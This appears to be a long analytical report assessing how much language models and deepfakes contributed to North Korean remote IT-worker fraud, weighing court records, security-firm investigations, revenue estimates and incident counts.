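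| Announcement of Knoot's and Prince's sentences, May 2026 | None | False and stolen identities |
| Announcement of the Ohio indictment, October 2026 | None | Stolen or fabricated documents |

Neither "language model" nor the name of any chatbot appears in the three long papers. The Massachusetts indictment mentions AI only when describing the defence contractor, which develops "artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". One of the operatives there downloaded files containing controlled military data, so AI appears in the case as a target of theft.

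The advertising is even less informative. In May 2024 the Justice Department seized twelve websites on which operatives had posed as American software firms. Some of the sites offered help with artificial intelligence and machine learning, but so did thousands of real software firms. The department also pointed to clumsy English on the sites, including a line it took for an attempted inspirational quotation: "Nor, moreover, is there anyone who loves pain because it is pain". The line is a translation of the passage from Cicero behind "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill a page. Someone had apparently copied a website template and left the filler in place, whereas a language model would probably have produced something more convincing.

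The court papers include altered images, but no claim that AI altered them. In the Florida indictment, prosecutors describe operatives putting their own photographs on identity documents with somebody else's details. Booth found two Ukrainian passports in the same American's name with different photographs and identical signatures, and took this as a sign of forgery. Didenko rejected a photograph that a customer had sent for one such passport because its poor quality would give the fake away. The customer had already bought a false driving licence for $80. Ordinary editing software is enough for this sort of work.

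Operatives who put their own faces on forged documents also have one less reason to use AI on a video call, because the face on the screen already matches the card. Only somebody who knows the real owner of the name would notice a problem. In January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, a man who spoke broken English interviewed for contract work with a government agency under a Pennsylvanian's name. The interviewer saw an Asian man, but the Pennsylvanian is white. The applicant apparently had no help that changed his face or made his English fluent.

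The check covers only the documents in the table, not the full indictments of Chapman, Knoot, the fourteen North Koreans or the Ohio group. One of those indictments could contain a reference to AI that the department left out of its announcements. But anyone who cites the prosecutions as proof of language-model use would need to point to such a passage, and the papers that describe the fraud in most detail do not contain one.

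### Why prosecutors need not prove it

None of the offences charged has AI use as an element, which explains much of the silence about AI in these cases. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show a scheme to get money through false statements that matter to the victim, carried out using electronic communications. A résumé with an invented career is equally false whether an operative, a freelancer or ChatGPT wrote it. Identity theft depends on whether the defendant had a right to use another person's details. Money laundering depends on where the money came from and why the defendant moved it, and the sanctions charges depend on whether anyone supplied services to North Korea without a licence. Some defendants are also charged with damaging computers, based on software that facilitators installed on employers' laptops without permission.

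The Massachusetts indictment lists fourteen methods, one of which is developing "fictitious personas, resumes, and online profiles" to match particular jobs. OpenAI saw people use ChatGPT for this, but the indictment does not discuss how the conspirators did it, because prosecutors had only to establish that they did. The list in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* has nearly the same wording.

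An allegation about AI would also give prosecutors more to prove and the defence more to dispute, without making a conviction any easier. Prosecutors already had stronger evidence. For one job, they could show the forged licence, an employment form signed under penalty of perjury, the delivery of the laptop to New Jersey and sixteen months of wages paid into an account that a defendant in Taiwan had opened. At least eight of the nine people whose convictions appear in the table of cases pleaded guilty, so in their cases there was no trial at which a lawyer might have asked who wrote the code.

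Investigators also looked in places unlikely to hold traces of AI, namely facilitators' homes, email accounts, messages and bank records. Conversations between an operative and a language model would be on the AI developer's servers or on a computer in China. The facilitators may not have known about these conversations, since they were paid to keep laptops switched on and had no reason to ask how the operatives wrote software.

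The lack of any mention of AI still counts as weak evidence, because prosecutors do include details they don't strictly need. The Massachusetts indictment has a photograph of a team of operatives, and Booth devoted several pages to customers haggling with Didenko over accounts and laptops. If those customers had often discussed chatbots, Booth might well have mentioned it in the affidavit. This gives some reason to doubt that AI was prominent in Didenko's dealings up to April 2024, but it has little bearing on what operatives were doing with Claude a year later.

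### What operatives managed before ChatGPT

Every scheme in the table of cases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The three Georgia men stopped that month, so operatives earned the $1.28 million in their case with almost no chance to use ChatGPT. The Ohio indictment is only two months old, but prosecutors date the scheme from 2019, and more than half of its span came before ChatGPT. The cases are therefore better evidence of what operatives could do without a chatbot than of what they do with one.

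By the prosecutors' account, the North Korean workers could do much of the work they were hired for. In June 2021 Jin Sung-Il, a North Korean living in China, got a job developing phone applications for a multinational retailer under a Mexican man's name, with that man's consent. Prince's company sent about eight invoices for the work, totalling nearly $76,000. In March 2022 Jin helped a second operative, Pak Jin-Song, get a job with the same retailer. The Serbian token company also hired a second North Korean on the recommendation of the one it already employed. This suggests that the employers were satisfied with the first workers, since a company is unlikely to take hiring advice from a programmer whose work it is unhappy with.

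The thefts in the Georgia indictment are stronger evidence of skill. One operative allegedly stole about $740,000 in March 2022 by changing the source code of two of his employer's smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. If the allegation is true, at least one operative could write working code in a specialised field eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

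Anthropic's conclusion that operatives appear unable to code without Claude therefore cannot be true of operatives in general, unless the earlier ones had help that prosecutors did not find. It could still be true of people who joined later, whom the court papers on hirings in 2021 do not cover. Prosecutors in both Florida and Massachusetts also call the operatives "highly skilled", but they do so in background passages that rely on the American agencies' 2022 guidance, not as a finding about the people in either case.

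Didenko's messages show what operatives bought when they could not buy help from a model. In January 2020 a customer asked him whether a woman on offer as a stand-in could handle the technical part of a job interview. Didenko answered that the stand-ins usually could not and "can just talk". He described the arrangement as "you write – they answer", meaning that the customer would type the answers and the stand-in would say them aloud. Didenko could instead provide a man with good English for an extra fee per interview.

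In 2020 the customer had to know the answer and type it in English while an interviewer waited. In the accounts that OpenAI described five years later, ChatGPT composed the answers, which is a real gain for an operative with weak English or gaps in technical knowledge. But operatives could already pay a stand-in to speak for them. Booth also found interview scripts in Didenko's email, and in late 2023 a security firm discovered North Korean guides to writing cover letters and résumés. To measure the uplift from AI in an interview, an assessor would have to compare it with the typed answers, scripts and paid speakers that operatives already had.

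### Who ends up convicted

All nine people whose convictions appear in the table of cases were facilitators rather than operatives. Eight are American, and the ninth, Didenko, was arrested in Poland and extradited. Jin and Pak are fugitives, and American courts cannot reach the ten people in China charged in Ohio. In May 2026 the department described Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth American "laptop farmers" sentenced in five months. The number of Americans reflects where police can make arrests and does not mean that Americans do most of the work.

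The convictions also establish some facts more firmly than others. Kejia Wang has admitted conspiring to commit fraud, launder money and steal identities. The eight people abroad accused of taking part in the same scheme have admitted nothing and are presumed innocent. The same is true of everyone charged in the Ohio case, including the two Americans under arrest.

The facilitators' cases give a fairly good idea of what their help cost. The three Georgia men kept at least $59,000 of about $1.28 million, or just under 5%. Knoot's share was about 6% and Prince's about 9%. The six American facilitators in the Massachusetts case took at least $696,000 of about $5 million, or close to 14%. Operatives also paid other people, so their total costs were higher. If AI could somehow have replaced everything these facilitators did, it would have saved the operatives roughly 5% to 14% of their earnings.

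The prosecutions cover only a small part of the fraud. The earnings in the table total less than $30 million over several years, even with some double counting, compared with the monitoring team's estimate of at least $350 million for 2024 alone. The prosecutions also lag well behind the fraud. Nearly three years passed between the search of Knoot's home and his sentence. A team that started in 2025 and relied on language models from the start might not appear in court records until 2027 or 2028, if ever.

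Courts have seen most of the evidence on addresses, identity papers and bank accounts, the parts of the fraud that a language model helps with least. They have seen very little of how operatives write applications, prepare for interviews and do their daily programming. Evidence connecting those tasks to a particular job and its pay would have to come from the operatives' own computers and messages, or from people who have worked beside them.

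## What investigators found inside the teams

Investigators have obtained evidence from inside a handful of teams. They have read operatives' files and messages, watched recordings of their screens and, in one case, set up a company and hired three operatives. They could often see who did each job and when that person used AI. AI developers saw the operatives' requests but not the rest of the team, and prosecutors mostly saw the facilitators.

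### How they got in

In October 2024 Microsoft found a store of files that operatives had carelessly left open to anyone on the internet. It contained photographs, résumés, guides to identity theft and a sheet tracking the workers' jobs and pay. GitLab, a company that stores programmers' code, found evidence in private projects that operatives kept on its service. Its February 2026 study describes a team of eight in Beijing, a group of developers mass-producing false identities, and two individual operatives who were probably in Russia.

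*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the security firm Recorded Future, draws on operatives' video recordings of their own screens, including during job interviews and work meetings. The firm does not explain how it obtained the recordings. It counted 22 personas but did not count the people behind them.

In June 2025 an operative applied for a job at Nisos, a firm that checks applicants and employees for its clients. Nisos staff invented a hurricane and asked how it had affected the applicant's home in Florida. The applicant reported minor rain and wind (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*). Nisos worked with law enforcement to use the applicant as an unwitting source for several months, and shipped a monitored laptop whose camera showed a closet full of other machines. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes the team of 22 operatives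 the firm found.

McKenzie gained a team's trust and was invited to two of its Slack workspaces. The North Koreans use one to talk among themselves and the other to deal with the head of an American staffing agency, who McKenzie believes is their facilitator. Nine active operatives were in Shenyang and Dalian, China, according to a member list from August 2026.

Two security researchers, Eldritch and García, used decoy computers. *Smile, You're on Camera* (December 2025) describes how they got in through a recruiter who was looking for people to lend their identities. García posed as an American programmer with a spare laptop. The recruiter and one helper logged in to what was actually a virtual machine, on which the security firm ANY.RUN recorded every click. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (August 2026) describes how the researchers invented a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three operatives.

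In 2025 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT published leaked files from a five-person team with more than 30 false identities. The team's expense sheets include AI subscriptions, according to CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*. CryptoNewz's *ZachXBT Exposes 5 North Korean Workers Running 30+ Fake Identities* lists the subscriptions alongside Social Security numbers, phone numbers and rented computers. The team evidently treated AI as an ordinary business expense, but the expense entries do not show what anyone used it for.

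| Investigator | Way in | People observed | AI seen, and for which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Files open to the public | No count | Photographs and forged papers; voice changing |
| GitLab | Private projects on its own service | Eight in Beijing, a group of developers, two individuals | Photographs for personas, in two of four cases |
| Recorded Future | Operatives' screen recordings | Several people behind 22 personas | Photographs, résumés, interview answers, help at work |
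| Nisos | An applicant and a monitored laptop | 22 | Résumés, interview answers |
| McKenzie | Invitations to two workspaces | Nine active operatives | Biographies, work histories, interview preparation |
| Eldritch and García, December 2025 | Posing as a facilitator | Two | Tools for applications and interviews |
| Eldritch and García, August 2026 | A fake company | Three employees and their recruiter | A forged licence, probable live translation, programming |
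| ZachXBT, 2025 | Leaked files | Five | Subscriptions, purpose unclear |

The investigators who gave numbers observed about fifty people between them, while the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted at least 1,000 North Korean IT workers in China alone. Some investigators may have observed the same people. The operatives Recorded Future observed had ties to Shenyang and used two Slack workspaces, one internal and one probably shared with outsiders. That description would also fit McKenzie's team, though this could be a coincidence, since many teams work in Shenyang. The recruiter from the first decoy study was definitely observed twice, since the same person tried to join the fake company in the second.

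Most of these investigators also sell security services. Nisos ends its account by offering its services to employers, and advertisements for ANY.RUN appear within the story of the fake start-up. The recordings are real, but the firms have a reason to pick their most alarming material and describe it as sophisticated or industrial. A team that lets an investigator in is also probably less careful than most.

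### Faces, papers and voices

The clearest evidence of AI use is in the photographs. In the files that Microsoft found, operatives had used face-swapping software to put their own faces on stolen identity documents, and had edited photos of themselves to replace ordinary surroundings with an office. Two of the résumés carried different versions of the same photograph. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) also describes AI as a cheap way to fabricate identities. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* reports that some operatives were using one generated photograph for several personas, which makes them easier to catch.

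The developers in GitLab's study went furthest, writing software that combined face-swapped portraits with forged passports and opened accounts in the invented names. One of them uploaded the group's database by mistake, so GitLab could count 135 identities as of September 2024. Just over 40% of the group's attempts to pass an identity check had succeeded. GitLab also found that the group had copied code from at least 48 private projects.

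Operatives still use older methods alongside the new ones. Another operative in GitLab's study ran 21 personas and used ordinary editing software to put the same face on documents for five of them. At the fake start-up, one new employee sent a photograph of somebody else's genuine driving licence. A colleague who claimed to live in Texas sent a Californian licence, and the image file contained traces of Google's Gemini. Eldritch and García considered that forgery almost trivial to detect, so AI had made the operative faster but had not improved the quality much.

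There is less evidence that operatives change their faces or voices during a live call. By June 2025 Microsoft had seen them experiment with voice-changing software, but it had not itself seen anyone combine an AI voice with AI video. It thought that doing so could one day let operatives interview without stand-ins. Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike, another security firm, considered it "very likely" that operatives already used live face-swapping. CrowdStrike had seen them search for such software and pay for subscriptions. That is good evidence of interest, but not of how often the software worked in front of an employer. Eldritch and García, who met their employees on camera every day, obtained hours of footage of faces and do not report any face-swapping.

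### Applications and interviews

The team Nisos investigated sent at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 job offers. Team leads set priorities and followed progress on a shared dashboard, while software generated résumés to match each advertisement. In Recorded Future's videos, operatives applied for 60 or more jobs a day and sometimes tried for the same job under several personas. Their customised version of ChatGPT wrote a senior programmer's résumé to fit whatever job description they gave it.

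Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* reports that 13% of applications led to an interview and 0.35% to an offer. But 0.35% of 166,893 applications would be 584 offers, not 76. The percentage makes sense if it refers to interviews, because 13% of the applications is about 21,700 interviews, and 76 is 0.35% of that. On this reading, the team needed about 2,200 applications and 285 interviews for each offer.

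That many interviews comes to about five per operative every working day, so many were probably short calls with recruiters. Even so, the success rate is poor for a team using AI. Generated résumés suit a team like this because wasted applications take almost no time, unlike wasted interviews. The team might have done even worse without AI, but Nisos has no figures for comparison.

In the interviews shown in Recorded Future's videos, software transcribed the interviewer's question, and the operative copied it into ChatGPT and read the answer aloud. Each persona had its own ChatGPT assistant, with instructions to stay in character and keep the life story consistent. Operatives often repeated answers word for word, even wrong ones, which Recorded Future attributes to poor English, a lack of knowledge of the subject, or both. In 2020, by contrast, Didenko's customers had to type the answers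 themselves for a paid stand-in to say.

Nisos also reports that operatives read ChatGPT's answers from their screens. It had suspected this during its own interview, where the applicant's eyes moved as if reading. Eldritch and García similarly believed that one of their new employees, Jack, who struggled with English and kept glancing away from the camera, was reading a live translation. At one staff meeting, Jack grew anxious as his turn to speak approached and got ready to fake passing out, presumably because the translation had failed. The videos that show an operative pasting in the question are much stronger evidence than eye movements alone, since a nervous candidate may also read from notes.

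In the first decoy study, the recruiter linked his browser account to the decoy computer, which loaded his add-ons, including tools that fill in application forms and suggest interview answers. Eldritch and García therefore know what he had installed, but they did not see him use these tools to get a job, because they kept crashing the machine to stop him from harming anyone.

### A recruit hired for her English

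McKenzie's newcomer, who went by Jasmine, introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev" but soon had to correct herself. The team had taken her on as a caller and left the programming to others.

The team lead gave Jasmine two to three weeks for her first task, building up her persona's accounts. Over several conversations, ChatGPT came up with the persona's university and home address and wrote her a five-minute spoken introduction. A standard prompt generated work histories, with rules meant to make them hard for an employer to check. The team was planning many more personas in a shared workbook, which had space for about 1,200 identities in eight countries, all female. Hundreds of the rows had a birthday but no name yet. A separate sheet held the bank details and credit scores of three real American women.

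For Jasmine's meeting with the client's chief executive, the team could leave the technical side to operatives who already worked for that client. It needed her for the conversation, because the client would expect to see and hear a plausible woman who could respond to whatever came up.

The team had three women for this role and planned hundreds of female personas for them, even though one might have expected AI to take over this role first. The men could, in principle, have used it to alter their faces and voices and read out the same introduction. We can only guess why they didn't. The software may not have been convincing enough for a live meeting, or a person with good English may have been available and cheap to hire.

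ChatGPT may even have made a caller like Jasmine more useful. Operatives were paying for stand-ins before language models existed, but somebody had to write the stand-in's life story and prepare her to tell it. With a model to do the writing, the team still needed a person to attend the meeting, but it could put a complete beginner in front of a client within days.

In other teams, observed by Nisos and Recorded Future, many operatives went to interviews themselves with ChatGPT's help. In those cases, the model may well have replaced a paid speaker. The team Nisos observed also used Americans, whom it called "natives", to sit in on interviews while operatives supplied the technical answers from abroad. It used both arrangements during the same nine months, so AI had not made human speakers obsolete there, even though operatives used it heavily.

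### Who does the programming

Nisos found that the team handled jobs in three ways after an offer. An American acted as the employee while an operative did the work, the operative did both, or the operative attended the meetings and passed the work to an outside contractor, whom the team called a "bidder". Each operative ran one to four personas and was responsible for getting all of the personas' work done.

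Operatives also rely on each other. In one of Recorded Future's videos, an operative chats with a helper during a staff meeting. The helper mentions having a birthday and being away, and suggests finding an easy assignment in the meantime. During the same call, a third person asks the operative for urgent help. McKenzie found an operative billing a client for work on a particular company's login software while admitting to colleagues that he had no experience with it. In such cases the employer is paying for a team, and nobody outside it can tell who wrote a given piece of code.

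Operatives also got help from language models. Recorded Future found that they set up customised ChatGPT assistants for their new jobs. Microsoft saw them ask AI tools for professional-sounding replies, technical answers and pieces of code, according to CyberScoop. CrowdStrike reported that they also used chatbots to help with messages and emails for several jobs at once. *Leak Reveals the Workaday Lives of North Korean IT Scammers* describes a group whose boss wanted everyone to work at least 14 hours a day. Its members chatted in English even with each other, and frequently used online translation to process the messages.

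The fake start-up offers the closest view of operatives working with a language model. Angelo was to write smart contracts, Jack the website's front end, and a third man, Lucas, its back end. They worked quickly and relied heavily on ChatGPT for code and for mundane questions they could have asked their employers. They looked up the basics of their own specialities and once pasted a web address into a field meant for a wallet address. Jack's pages looked machine-made and much like many other sites. Eldritch and García describe the group as "short-skilled".

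This supports part of what Anthropic inferred from its chat records. The three men had presented themselves as experienced programmers but needed a model for simple things. However, Eldritch and García were sabotaging them by cutting the network connection, making the mouse pointer disappear and wiping unsaved work, which caused some of the fumbling. The recruiter's plan was also for the men to rob the company, so they may not have cared much about the quality of its website.

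Other operatives were clearly better. The identity group GitLab described built and maintained its own complex system, starting in 2021. In one of Recorded Future's videos, a manager praises an operative's coding before complaining about a last-minute absence. ChatGPT or a colleague may deserve some of the praise, but neither could fix the absence. Recorded Future saw interviews for one persona overlap with meetings at another persona's job, and operatives tended to choose the interview. A model can draft several employees' messages in the time one person used to need, but an operative can still attend only one meeting properly at a time.

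By March 2026 Microsoft had seen early experiments with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, but not large-scale use. It attributed the limited use to doubts about reliability and the risk to the operation. Agents have improved considerably since then. The operatives at the fake start-up had a programming tool with AI built in, but in the scenes Eldritch and García describe, they were still copying ChatGPT's suggestions between programs by hand.

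### What the helpers cost, and what one team earned

The recruiter in the first decoy study offered García 10% of the salary for the use of García's identity and laptop, or 20% if García also attended the interviews. The team Nisos investigated paid much more to Americans who acted as the employee throughout, probably half the salary, and offered $300 to anyone who would take a drug test.

The facilitators in the court cases kept roughly 5% to 14% of the operatives' earnings, mostly for hosting laptops and handling identities and money. A stand-in who appears at every meeting costs far more, so a team that could replace one with software would save far more. The operative in Moscow whom GitLab studied was already trying to work without stand-ins. He used AI to produce professional portraits, but he still needed addresses in the United States and Britain, so he looked for helpers there who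 would only keep a laptop running for a fixed fee.

The Beijing team's accounts are the only ones here that cover a team's income from before ChatGPT's release to well after it. The manager kept more than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. In the team's reviews from 2020, members were assessed on their earnings, laundry duties, haircuts and loyalty to the party. Between January 2022 and September 2025, the team earned $1.64 million against a target of $1.88 million. That target was equivalent to between $5,000 and $6,000 per person a month, little more than half the quota that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports.

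The team also kept notes on how each facilitator wrote, so that another member could take over a project without the client noticing a change. A language model could now imitate a facilitator's style from a few samples, but GitLab does not mention this team using AI. The team may not have used it, or the manager may not have recorded it.

The team earned the most in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and its worst quarter was the third quarter of 2025. GitLab suspects that employers had become more aware of the fraud, and one of the team's strongest earners left for North Korea around that time. If the others were using language models, any extra income did not make up for these losses.

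## How much AI added to the fraud

The chat records and screen recordings are good evidence that language models made the fraud easier, so that an operative spends less time or money on each job. It is harder to tell whether the fraud also grew, with more operatives, more jobs and more money for the North Korean government. The only figures for the whole fraud are rough estimates of revenue, and counts of incidents depend on how hard people looked for them.

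### Where the revenue estimates come from

A UN Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea until 2024, when a Russian veto ended its work. In March 2024, the panel estimated that North Korean IT workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year, with about 3,000 working abroad and 1,000 at home, according to RFA's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which replaced the panel, later estimated $350 million to $800 million for 2024.

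Some accounts give only the higher number. Hyde (2026), writing for the website American Greatness, attributes an estimate of nearly $800 million for 2024 to the U.S. Treasury. This is probably the monitoring team's estimate without its lower end, since the United States belongs to the team and the figure matches the top of its range. A CSIS publication also repeats the range of $350 million to $800 million without confirming it.

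The monitoring team attributes its range to information from a member government and shows no calculation. The UN panel's range looks like a headcount multiplied by a guess at earnings, and the headcount may be old. The same numbers, 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea, appear in the monitoring team's report as one government's estimate for 2021. If the panel used that estimate, its range depends on a count from before ChatGPT was released. The panel had been far less certain in 2023, when it thought that between 3,000 and 10,000 were working abroad.

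Dividing the money by the number of workers gives a rough check on both ranges:

| Estimate | Workers at home and abroad | Revenue per year | Implied revenue per worker per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, March 2024 | About 4,000 | $250–600 million | $5,200–12,500 |
| Monitoring team, for 2024 | 1,450–3,200 | $350–800 million | About $20,000 |

The $20,000 figure comes from dividing the lowest revenue by the fewest workers and the highest revenue by the most. Dividing the lowest revenue by the most workers gives $9,100 per worker, and dividing the highest revenue by the fewest gives $46,000.

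Neither result fits well with what the same bodies report about pay. The UN panel also gave monthly earnings of $15,000 to $60,000 for workers abroad, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea*. At $60,000 each, 3,000 workers would bring in more than $2 billion a year, so that figure can only describe the best earners, or perhaps whole teams. The monitoring team's pay figures, by contrast, are too low to produce the $800 million at the top of the range. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) takes from them a typical income of $3,500 to $10,000 a month. Even if all 3,200 workers earned $10,000, the total would be $384 million a year, less than half that amount.

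A few very high earners could account for some of the gap, since the monitoring team believes some workers bring in $100,000 a month. The headcount, which the team calls conservative, may also be too low. The total may also include thefts. In 2024, probable operatives took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from a game called Munchables, and counting that as workers' revenue would noticeably change the total. 38 North criticizes the monitoring team for not clearly distinguishing between earning wages and hacking.

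The table suggests that revenue per worker rose sharply, as we would expect if language models let each operative hold more jobs. But part of the increase comes from the smaller headcount, and the two bodies may have counted workers differently. Passing work to freelancers would also raise revenue per worker, because freelancers add to revenue but are not counted as workers.

The $600 million and $800 million figures are the upper ends of two overlapping ranges from different bodies, so the difference between them is not evidence that revenue grew by a third. The only comparison of two years by a single body came from the monitoring team, which thought that revenue was modestly lower in 2024 than in 2023, even though operatives were by then using language models.

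### Counting cases

Companies' own counts point to rapid growth. CrowdStrike, which investigates intrusions for other firms, handled more than 320 incidents involving operatives in the year to mid-2025. That was 220% more than the year before (Gerut, 2025), so it must have handled about 100 in the earlier year.

The count includes only the incidents that somebody finds, so it can rise even if the fraud doesn't. Suppose 500 operatives worked for CrowdStrike's customers in both years. If investigators found 20% of them in the first year and 64% in the second, CrowdStrike would have reported 100 incidents and then 320. A company that gains customers will also find more operatives, even if its methods stay the same.

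Investigators and employers had good reasons to search harder in that period, and CSIS lists several from 2024. The United States began a programme in March to find laptop farms, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain issued warnings to employers. A cybersecurity company also published a full account of an operative's attempt to infiltrate it, including the interviews and the identity check. By the end of the year, employers could consult a checklist for detecting the fraud.

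Better detection can also raise the incident count by making operatives change jobs more often. An operative whose employer notices after two years causes one incident in that time. If employers notice after four months, the same operative causes six, and probably earns less because of the gaps between jobs. This could explain why CrowdStrike's incident count tripled around the time the monitoring team saw revenue fall slightly.

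Amazon's figures cover an earlier stage, the job application. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected operatives since April 2024. Applications it linked to North Korea had grown by 27% each quarter during 2025, a rate that would multiply them by about 2.6 in a year. Amazon was also getting better at spotting these applicants, but better detection alone is unlikely to explain such fast growth, which is consistent with investigators' findings about automated résumés.

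More applications do not necessarily lead to more jobs, though. The team that Nisos observed appears to have needed about 2,200 applications for each offer, and employers that receive many generated résumés may become harder to impress. Amazon's numbers are therefore better evidence that AI made applying easier than that it got more operatives hired.

Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a security company was finding one or two suspected cases a day, or roughly 365 to 730 a year. This figure cannot be used to extend CrowdStrike's series, which counts incidents that investigators have handled rather than suspected cases.

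All these counts wrongly include some people and miss others. In October 2026 the FBI warned employers that strict screening for operatives carries an unusually high risk of accusing honest workers. It also noted that North Korea's role can be hard to see when a freelancer in another country does the work. An employer who finds a Pakistani programmer behind an American name may fire the programmer without learning who arranged the job. Many companies that find an operative keep quiet because they could lose customers or be sued.

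The range of jobs may be widening too. Huntress, another security firm, described five cases from 2026 in IT, sales and medicine. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* lists AI tools among the methods, along with stolen identities, forged documents and proxies (people who stand in for the operative). Sales depends much more on fluent conversation than on code, so operatives might move into it because language models help them converse, or because their team hired a fluent speaker. The five cases show that operatives try for such jobs, but not that they do so more than before.

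### Growth and losses without AI

The fraud had other reasons to grow. The largest was the pandemic, which opened up remote jobs before ChatGPT was released. The CSIS researchers believe that operatives also improved their technical abilities and disguises in those years. All the schemes in the main court cases had started by then or soon after.

High individual earnings are not new either. In 2022 American agencies warned that some North Koreans were earning as much as $300,000 a year, according to ITPro's *Don't hire North Korean IT workers, FBI warns*. That is $25,000 a month, more than the average implied by the monitoring team's figures for 2024. Some operatives evidently held several jobs, or one highly paid job, without using a chatbot.

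Since 2024, prosecutors have charged facilitators, agents have seized laptops, and many more employers have learned what to look for, all of which push revenue down. The CSIS researchers report that stricter American enforcement led some operatives to turn to Europe in the second half of 2024. A fall in revenue under these conditions does not mean that AI had no effect. If language models raised the amount operatives could earn by 20%, and enforcement then removed a quarter of it, total revenue would still fall by 10%, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9.

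The revenue estimates also predate current AI tools. The FBI had seen facilitators helping operatives pay for AI models by May 2024, so the figures for that year cover some AI use. But the programming tools of 2024 were far weaker than those available now, and the monitoring team's range ends before the use that Anthropic described in 2025. AI could have had a large effect on revenue in 2025 or 2026 that doesn't appear in any estimate cited here.

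### False faces on live video

A convincing live deepfake could replace the person who appears on camera in a remote interview, who is one of the more expensive helpers. Criminals were trying this before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022, the FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* reported complaints from employers that an applicant's lips did not match the words, or that a cough could be heard but not seen. The FBI's description of the complaints did not connect those applicants to North Korea.

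In January 2025, the FBI told employers in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* that operatives were using AI and face-swapping in video interviews. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, ESET has also found operatives swapping their own faces for those of the people they impersonate during live calls. These findings are firmer evidence than CrowdStrike's, which was that operatives had looked for face-swapping software and paid for it, and they show that some operatives have gone beyond experiments. Neither the FBI nor ESET gives a figure for how often operatives swap faces or how often it gets them hired.

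In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard the technique was. One researcher with no experience of altering images, using a five-year-old computer, took 70 minutes to make a false identity that worked on live video. The result is good evidence that cost and skill are no longer much of a barrier. It is weaker evidence about whether the face would fool someone who had read the warnings during a long interview, or colleagues in meetings every morning for a year.

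The joint alert of July 2026 reported that operatives were increasingly likely to use proxies in interviews, and that some proxies even met clients in person to win their trust. If live deepfakes worked reliably and took an hour to make, teams should have needed fewer people to appear for them. Some of the demand for proxies may come from employers who respond to deepfakes by asking to meet in an office.

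### Whether the operatives are skilled

How much AI added to the daily work depends on what the operatives could do without it. Anthropic wrote that they appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. In July 2026, the FBI and agencies from ten other countries took nearly the opposite view. They wrote that North Korean IT workers "often possess high-level skills" and look for work on websites, phone applications, software and blockchain projects, and that some may earn money from fraudulent currency trading with automated systems they developed themselves. The agencies described AI as a way to hide identities and to write convincing profiles and messages in a second language, but not as a substitute for programming ability.

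The alert is a warning to employers, so the agencies gave no evidence for their view of the operatives' skills. American officials had described the workers as highly skilled since 2022, and the agencies may have repeated the description without checking whether it still held. Anthropic could examine actual requests, but only from people who used Claude. The agencies and Anthropic could both be right about the people they had in mind, since "often" allows for many weak programmers.

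There is good evidence that ability varies a great deal between teams. The people who robbed Munchables understood its smart contracts well enough to exploit them, but struggled to move the stolen money. 38 North concludes that their skills were more like those of contract developers than of professional hackers. The three men at the fake start-up, by contrast, looked up the basics of their own specialities. McKenzie's newcomer had no technical skills, and her team wanted her for her English.

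Selection bias probably explains another part of the disagreement. Weak programmers need help more often, so they would be overrepresented in an AI developer's records. Suppose that 30% of operatives are weak and that each sends ten times as many requests as a strong one. The weak operatives would then send 81% of all requests (300 of every 370), so an analyst reading requests at random would see mostly weak programmers even though 70% of operatives could program well.

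The operatives may also have lost skills they once had. Someone who wrote good code in 2021 but has handed most of it to a chatbot since 2023 could be out of practice. This would explain why the workers in the older court cases were skilled and those in Anthropic's records seem helpless, but nobody has published observations of the same operative's programming before and after adopting chatbots. The limited evidence on learning suggests that operatives were gaining skills instead. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, saw North Koreans use chatbots heavily during interviews and after being hired. The Record reports that they were typically learning programming languages and other skills the job required. Some of the basic questions in Anthropic's records may therefore have come from experienced programmers.

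The monitoring team's counts show no rise in the number of North Korean operatives. They give 1,450 to 3,200 workers at home and abroad in early 2025, compared with about 4,000 in 2021. The number should be rising if language models have freed North Korea from relying on graduates of its elite universities, as Anthropic argued.

That is a problem for Anthropic's theory but does not rule it out. The more recent count is deliberately cautious, and one government told the monitoring team that North Korea was still increasing the number of teams it sends abroad. New recruits would also take time to appear in the counts. Later counts will not easily settle the matter, because companies in Russia planned to take on nearly 400 more North Korean IT workers, which is more than were already in the country. Closer relations between Russia and North Korea could explain that increase without AI.

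Variation between teams and the selection of weaker users can explain most of the conflict in the evidence, and there is direct evidence of the variation between teams. If so, language models make the largest difference to the least able operatives, who might otherwise lose their jobs or need a colleague to do their work, while strong programmers mainly save time.

### What the time is worth

An operative can turn time saved by AI into money only by getting and keeping another job. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes operatives using AI to keep up several jobs at once. Okta calls AI "integral" to getting the jobs, based on research into online services used by people whom American authorities and other trusted parties had identified as North Korean agents. The research shows operatives using AI throughout the process, but they held several jobs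 at once before they had it, so the gain from AI has to be measured by the number of additional jobs.

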